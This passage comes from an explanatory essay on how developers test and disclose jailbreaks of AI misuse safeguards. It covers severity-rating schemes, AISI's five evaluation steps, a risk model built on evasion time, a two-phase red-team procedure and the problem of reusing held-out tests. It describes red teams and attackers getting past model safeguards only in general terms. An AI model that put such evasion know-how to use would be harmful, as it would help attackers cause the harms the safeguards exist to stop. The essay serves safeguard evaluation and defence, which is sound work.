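The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI support public programmes but warn that developers need sound security practices first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also want developers to deal with weaknesses found in internal reviews before inviting outsiders. Professional Security notes that the advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

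The two agencies also caution that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave open how public such programmes should be and how companies should handle attacks that work on several models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them, and tell every affected company and relevant government body at the same time. The companies would have a limited time to fix the flaws before the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

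In the three-company example, a clearinghouse would give all three the same warning, but it couldn't make the third company act. It would also hold working attacks on several leading models, so a leak from it could do more harm than a leak from one company.

Developers can also share attacks privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information about how much the members use the agreement. That information would also help in interpreting tests, because a red team may believe its attacks are new to a developer that has already received them from a competitor.

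### Common severity ratings

Companies that share findings need a way to agree on which are most urgent. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with industry partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers jailbreaks used for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains the Forum's scoring. The two drafts compare as follows:

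| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** what the attacker can do beyond existing tools | Top score of 4 for expert-level help with severe consequences | Top score of 3 if the model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| **Breadth, or scope:** how many tasks the method works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
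| **Ease of use:** how much skill and effort an attack takes | Higher when the model does more of the work | 0 if an expert must steer it; 3 if a novice can automate an attack |
| **Ease of discovery** | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; top score if it is public | 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
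| **Overall rating** | The sum gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which reviewers may raise but not lower | Severity (the first two scores) and likelihood (the other two) give a rating from low to critical |

Both drafts give capability gain special weight. In Anthropic's draft, a score of 0 ends the assessment and makes the finding "informational". In the Forum's, capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. The Forum adds that a finding that scores 0 may still need attention through ordinary security practices.

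Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the later proposal. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its framework before then.

A common severity scale could help developers decide which repairs to make first, a purpose Business Standard also describes. It could also make test results more informative. For example, a count of findings at each severity level would have shown whether Fable 5's bounty found any narrow jailbreaks.

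Severity differs from robustness, however, because both scales measure capability gain relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time could have received a severe rating. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw, even though the safeguard would have failed in the same way.

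Amazon's method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards would probably also have scored 0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. Poor safeguards at another company can also lower a jailbreak's rating, because the jailbreak adds less if attackers can easily get the same help from that company's model.

Experience in software security suggests that relying on a single score can mislead. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gave companies a shared language but became a poor guide to which flaws needed urgent repair. It rated severity without considering whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or what the affected system did. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot may matter much less than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls important infrastructure.

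Resilient Cyber also questions whether companies should own the scale used to rate failures of their own products. It would prefer that an organisation such as OWASP, a software security group, own it. OWASP is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, and the article's author is a founding member of that project.

Neither draft's four dimensions include the number of companies a jailbreak affects, although this matters for deciding whom to warn. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of its score out of 10 on the share of companies affected and 15% on the share of models affected. The remaining 60% depends equally on how many harmful subjects the method works for and on the fidelity of the answers.

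A developer can't use these ratings to determine how many attacks remain undiscovered. Even ease of discovery is rated only for attacks that somebody has already found. Suppose one developer reports 20 minor jailbreaks after 5,000 hours of red teaming and another reports none after 50 hours. The second developer's safeguards may be weaker despite its better ratings, because its red team spent much less time looking for attacks.

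## How can a test both improve a safeguard and measure it?

A developer that hides its red team's findings from its engineers gets a more reliable measurement but leaves the weaknesses in place. If it shares the findings, the safeguards improve, but a second test by the same people may mostly cover attacks the engineers have already dealt with. The UK AI Security Institute wants its work with developers both to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help companies strengthen their systems. A developer can both improve and measure its safeguards if it uses one group of attackers to find weaknesses and another to measure robustness, and doesn't change the tested system until the second group has finished.

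### Five steps from the AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute proposed five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards. In the first step, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. For example, a usage rule against cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out.

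Next the developer lists its safeguards. AISI counts among these "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. A process for patching newly reported jailbreaks would presumably count as one, so the test should cover it as well as the classifiers.

The third step is to gather evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it important that third parties collect this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. The developer then plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was good enough at launch. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why. AISI would like outsiders to review and criticise this justification, and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template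 for developers' own assessments.

A third-party test can still overstate robustness, because the developer may already know a long-standing tester's methods. When AISI announced the five steps, it asked for third parties but didn't specify that they should be new to the developer.

### The requests and the red team

Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at AISI, turned the five steps into a detailed example of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its chatbot adds less than a certain amount of risk from novices trying to cause large-scale harm.

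Experts on the threat write the harmful requests. They should cover each stage of the attacker's project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If these requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the experts can substitute milder ones, but the developer must justify the substitution. Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to keep the requests, and the process for generating them, from the team that builds the safeguards.

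The red team consists of members of the public in a bounty programme and contractors hired for their skill at getting past safeguards. Contractors receive a wage plus a bonus based on how much risk they demonstrate, while bounty participants earn money only for requests they get answered. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a launch that shareholders would profit from. Many of these recommendations come from AISI's third step.

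The developer also removes contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. This raises the team's average skill but could reduce the diversity that Clymer and colleagues also want, because someone with an unusual approach may find nothing for weeks and then find what everyone else missed.

The red team can use anything a novice could get, including other AI models, social media and jailbreaks sold on black markets. If someone posts a jailbreak online during the test, the team should be able to find it as quickly as a criminal would.

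### Curves, bans and patches

The developer plots the number of requests each red teamer fulfils against time to get the evasion-cost curves mentioned earlier. It then combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate how long attackers would need to fulfil larger numbers of requests.

In the separate test of account bans described earlier, the red team can't legally try some methods, such as buying stolen identities, so experts estimate how much time those methods would save an attacker. The developer needs to repeat this test only when its identity checks change.

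Patching is harder to test fairly. The hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on new jailbreaks. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update, while a novice building a weapon could use only a few answers a day before going back to other work. Clymer and colleagues therefore patch every 24 hours or after a red teamer has gotten a certain number of requests answered (three in their example), whichever comes first.

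If red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer has few chances to see how well patching works. It can then make several variations of each jailbreak, give them to different red teamers, and see how well each one does once the patching process responds.

The safety case also has a rule that the developer "does not train against red team queries except via vulnerability patching". This is meant to prevent overfitting, where the safeguards become good at stopping this particular team and little else. Engineers may not spend a month studying the team's transcripts and then count the team's later failures as evidence of robustness. Any repair made during the test has to come from the process that will also run in deployment, and at a comparable speed, so that the test measures the safeguard together with its ability to recover.

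This works only if the test also copies how the developer would find out about an attack. In Clymer and colleagues' patching process, the developer learns of jailbreaks from output classifiers, the internet and the bounty programme. A criminal with a private jailbreak won't submit it to a bounty, and the classifiers may not detect it. A red teamer, however, has to submit every successful answer for grading. If the developer patches every jailbreak revealed this way, the test result will reflect repairs the developer might never make in deployment. During the test, the developer should patch only the jailbreaks that its monitoring detected or that it would have learned about another way, and leave the rest until the test is over.

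### From evasion time to risk

Clymer and colleagues then estimate how much the delay reduces the danger. The central equation of their "uplift model" is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where

- r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered;
- Q is the number of requests a novice gets through per day with an unguarded model, so r/Q is the number of days those requests take;
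- E(r) is the total time, in days, the attacker spends evading the safeguards to get those r answers;
- p_pre(t) is the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds if the attacker spends t days on it with the unguarded model;
- p_post(t) is the same chance with the guarded model.

Here, the safeguards change how long it takes an attacker to get a given set of answers, but not what the attacker can achieve with them. E(r) varies between attackers, so the full model treats it as a random variable, but a single value is enough to show how inflation affects the result.

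Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and can use five a day. With an unguarded model, this takes ten days. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 20 days, for a total of 30. But the developer has trained the safeguards on this team's favourite attacks, and an outsider using other methods would need only ten extra days, for a total of 20.

The effect on risk depends on how long attackers are willing to keep going. For example, a test might estimate that attackers need 30 days to get fifty answers when they really need 20. If 10% of attackers would persist for 30 days and 30% for 20 days, then out of 100 attempts a year the developer expects 10 to reach the fiftieth answer, but 30 will. Overestimating the evasion time by 50% has led the developer to underestimate the number of successful attempts by a factor of three.

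To get the yearly risk, the model adds up the chance of success over all attackers:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) is the distribution of time spent per attempt. Suppose the answers are useless until the attacker has all 50, and then give a 20% chance of success. The developer expects two successes a year, but the true figure is six. Clymer and colleagues also subtract the risk that would exist without the chatbot. If one attempt a year would succeed anyway, the developer estimates that the chatbot adds one success a year, when it adds five.

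These numbers are invented, and a different pattern of persistence would give a different error. For example, if partial answers were useful, some attackers who gave up early would still have a chance of success, and the gap would probably be smaller. The calculation errs in the opposite direction if the developer treats the times of testers with inside access as an outsider's.

Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values, but they also worry that too much caution amounts to raising false alarms. Even so, having to write the assumptions down is useful. A developer that reports only "20 days to evade" leaves readers to guess whether that is a lot, and the answer depends heavily on how many attackers would give up between day 20 and day 30.

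The model can also be used to estimate how quickly a developer has to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to everyone and the safeguards stopped working. With their example values, three months passed before the risk exceeded the acceptable level, so a developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. A one-month response would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future work.

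### A test in two phases

These parts can be combined into a single procedure. The first phase is for improving the safeguard and the second for grading it.

1. Outside experts write the harmful requests and divide them at random into two sets. The developer sees only the first. It also states in advance what result the safeguard must achieve before release.
2. In the open phase, a red team with full inside access works on the first set, reports everything it finds and helps the developer with repairs. The developer doesn't present any score from this phase as a measure of robustness.
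3. The developer freezes a copy of the whole system, including the models, blocking thresholds, policy and surrounding software. Only the patching process that will run in deployment stays on.
4. A fresh red team, whose methods and findings the developer hasn't seen, attacks the frozen copy using the second set of requests. An independent referee grades the answers and holds the transcripts until the end.
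5. The fresh team then discloses everything and the developer makes repairs. The repaired system is a new system, and another new team has to grade it.

A strict reading of Clymer and colleagues' rule would forbid the open phase, because the developer trains on its findings by any means it likes. But the people who produce those findings don't grade the safeguards, so training on them can overfit the safeguards to the graders only if the two teams attack in the same way. Two teams from the same company, trained by the same people, may well do so. After the test, the referee should compare the two teams' methods and report how much they overlapped.

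The developer also has to decide what to tell the fresh team. If there are enough people, it can divide them at random into two groups and give only one group inside access. The uninformed group then estimates how much effort an outsider would need, while the informed group looks for remaining weaknesses. Because the groups have different purposes, the developer should report their results separately.

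Testing only the new version doesn't show how much the exchange helped, so some of the fresh team should attack the version from before the repairs. Suppose six people attack the old version and need a median of ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, and six others attack the new version and need a median of 40. The repairs would have made the safeguard about four times as hard to break for people whose methods the developer had never seen, though the estimate is very uncertain with groups this small. If the original red team also returned and needed 80 hours on the new version, the difference between 80 and 40 would roughly estimate the inflation, provided the two teams had done equally well on the old version.

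The referee should also check that the frozen copy behaves like the real product. AISI could not check OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem in its copy. Running a few ordinary requests and known attacks through both systems on the first day could reveal such a fault in time to fix it.

### Why a held-out test wears out

Using one secret set of attacks or requests for every grade would take less work, but the set could stop being an independent test once developers used its results to change the safeguard. Machine-learning researchers have long reused test data in a similar way. They train a program on one set of examples and check it on another, called the holdout set. The first check is fair because nobody used the holdout examples to build the program. But then the builders look at the score, change the program and check it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues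 (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that each new version then depends on what the builders learned from earlier checks, so the holdout set no longer provides an independent test.

Reusing a test can overstate robustness even if the developer sees only the scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 100 secret attacks. Each version blocks 90% of such attacks in general, and their misses are unrelated. By luck, the best of the 20 will block about 95 of the 100. If the developer chooses that version and reports its score, the score will overstate robustness by about five percentage points.

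Dwork and colleagues show that the builders' risk of being misled by a holdout set depends on how much information they receive from it. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k sequences of answers they could have reacted to, so their chance of being misled is at most 2^k times what it would be for an analysis planned in advance. If that original chance is one in 100,000, ten answers raise the limit to about 1%, and 17 raise it above 100%, where it no longer guarantees anything. A written account of a jailbreak contains thousands of bits of information, far more than 17 yes-or-no answers.

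Their proposed remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, reveals as little as possible about the holdout set. If a program does about as well on the holdout set as it did in training, the analyst learns only that the two results are close. If it does noticeably worse, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. The same data can then support a very large number of checks, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. Organisers had tried to control it by rounding scores and limiting how often people could submit. Blum and Hardt's algorithm has stronger guarantees and also worked well on submissions from a real contest.

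For safeguards, this suggests that the referee should tell the developer only whether the frozen system met the required result, until the test set is no longer needed for testing. Thresholdout's mathematical guarantees don't apply here, though, because they require examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and attackers choose their methods and change them when a safeguard improves.

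There is also good evidence that reusing a test set can do less harm than the theory suggests. For years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same public test pictures from a collection called CIFAR-10. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures as similar as possible to the old ones and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10%. The newest classifiers lost less than the older ones, although their builders had had the most time to learn from the old test. If the classifiers had overfitted to that test, the newest should have lost the most. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern for a much larger collection. The classifiers ranked in almost the same order on the new pictures, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new.

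This is reassuring for a developer that sees only scores, but less so for one that receives the attacks themselves. That developer can train on the attacks directly, whereas the builders of image classifiers weren't supposed to train on the test pictures. Attackers can also adapt to a better safeguard, while pictures don't change in response to a better classifier. The safeguard experiments described earlier are a closer comparison, and they give more reason for concern because detectors did far worse on new prompts or against adaptive attackers.

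In the image results, accuracy fell on new pictures apparently because the classifiers were sensitive to small differences between the two sets, and probably not because of overfitting. A fresh red team with a new set of requests may likewise get a different result because the requests are harder or easier. This is another reason to have some of the team attack the old version of the safeguard with the same requests.

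### What the procedure costs

Skilled attackers are the scarcest resource. Suppose a fresh team spends 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Assuming discoveries happen at random at a constant rate, the developer can be 95% confident only that such attackers would need more than about 67 hours on average to find one. To claim an average of more than 1,000 hours with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 hours without a success, or 25 people working full time for three weeks. Once those people have disclosed their methods, they no longer count as a fresh team for that developer.

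Testers who have worked with one developer may still be fresh for another, so developers could exchange teams, although this works less well if the companies also share findings. A small developer could recruit one team and randomly divide it before the test begins, so that half work in the open phase and the other half are kept apart to measure the safeguard. Each phase then gets only half the effort. Automated attackers that the developer has kept out of training, like those OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, are easier to keep fresh, but the competition run by Nasr and colleagues suggests that a crowd of people will find attacks that an automated search misses.

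Release dates also limit how much testing is possible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent before AISI had finished checking the repairs, and a second phase would have taken even longer. The hardest case is when a fresh team breaks the system a week before launch, leaving the developer enough time to repair the weakness but not to get a new score. The developer should then publish the score of the unrepaired version. If the repair hasn't introduced a new weakness, that score probably understates the robustness of the released product, but it is more useful than a perfect score from rerunning the attack that the developer has just fixed.

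Withholding findings can also be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so each day a finding is withheld may let users of a released model do harm that the developer could have prevented. This matters much less before release, because the public can't use the model yet. After release, the frozen copy largely solves the problem. The referee reports any serious finding to the developer immediately, the developer fixes the live product, and the copy stays unchanged until the test ends. The grade then describes a slightly older version, and the developer should say so.

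Some would go further and replace occasional graded tests with continuous testing. Clymer and colleagues generally favour this, because a developer that tests only occasionally has to guess how its safeguards perform between tests, which they consider hard to do well. In their approach, the red team keeps looking for vulnerabilities for months after release, possibly through a bounty programme. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the result as a continuous signal of risk that lets the developer respond before the risk becomes unacceptable.

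Continuous testing is clearly better for catching new attacks, and a developer can hardly do without it after release. But it has two weaknesses as a measurement. First, the developer gradually learns how its regular testers work, so if they find the safeguard harder to break over time, that may partly reflect the developer's familiarity with their methods. Second, Clymer and colleagues point out that testers will eventually face requests they have already fulfilled. They will know the right answer and can spot the model's mistakes, which a novice couldn't, so the safeguard may look weaker. A bounty that keeps attracting new people suffers less from the first problem. The best arrangement is probably to run a bounty all the time and bring in a fresh team for each major change to the safeguards, such as a new architecture.

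### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a safeguard's grade only if they know what the attackers and defenders each knew at the time of the test. Developers' reports are inconsistent even about simpler tests, such as those of what a model can do in chemistry and biology, where nobody is adapting to the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These reports were among the most detailed available, yet each included useful information that the others left out.

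GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to report in a standard way how easily people can bypass their safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do. It also asks them to report refusals of harmless prompts and to explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Each major version of the product should have separate results, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. These would all help, but two developers could give identical answers even if only one had trained on its testers' attacks, so a standard also needs a record of what testers and developers share with each other.

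Such a record could be short. Here is one for an imaginary test that followed the two-phase procedure:

| Date | What happened | What the attackers knew | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Experts finished 100 harmful requests | Nothing yet | 50 of the requests |
| 3 March to 11 April | First red team attacked versions 1 to 6 | Policy, classifier scores and design | Every finding as it came in |
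| 14 April | Developer froze version 7 | – | All findings so far |
| 15 April to 5 May | Fresh team attacked version 7 with the other 50 requests | Half the team: only what users see. The other half: the same as the first team | One urgent finding, on 22 April |
| 6 May | Fresh team disclosed nine findings | – | All findings and all 100 requests |
| 12 May | Developer released version 8 | – | Repairs to version 7 had passed a rerun of the nine attacks |

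The table shows that the grade applies to version 7, that nobody has graded the product on sale, and that the 100 requests can't be reused for the next grade. If the developer had seen all the requests in March, or if the same team had attacked in both phases, it would show that too.

The report should also give the hours each group spent and the flags it raised. It should disclose the team's earlier work for the developer, who paid the team, and whether the developer could stop the test or veto publication. It should give results for the old and new versions under the same conditions, and list any changes that automatic patching made during the test. The results should be dated because safeguards and attacks change quickly. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, for instance, dates its results to a single week in July 2026.

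Companies may soon have less choice about what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the published safety commitments of twelve companies, notes that new laws increasingly build these commitments into reporting requirements. Developers have good reasons to withhold prompts, classifier designs and the details of unrepaired weaknesses, but those reasons don't apply to the dates on which attackers and defenders exchanged information, or to the version number of the system that was graded.
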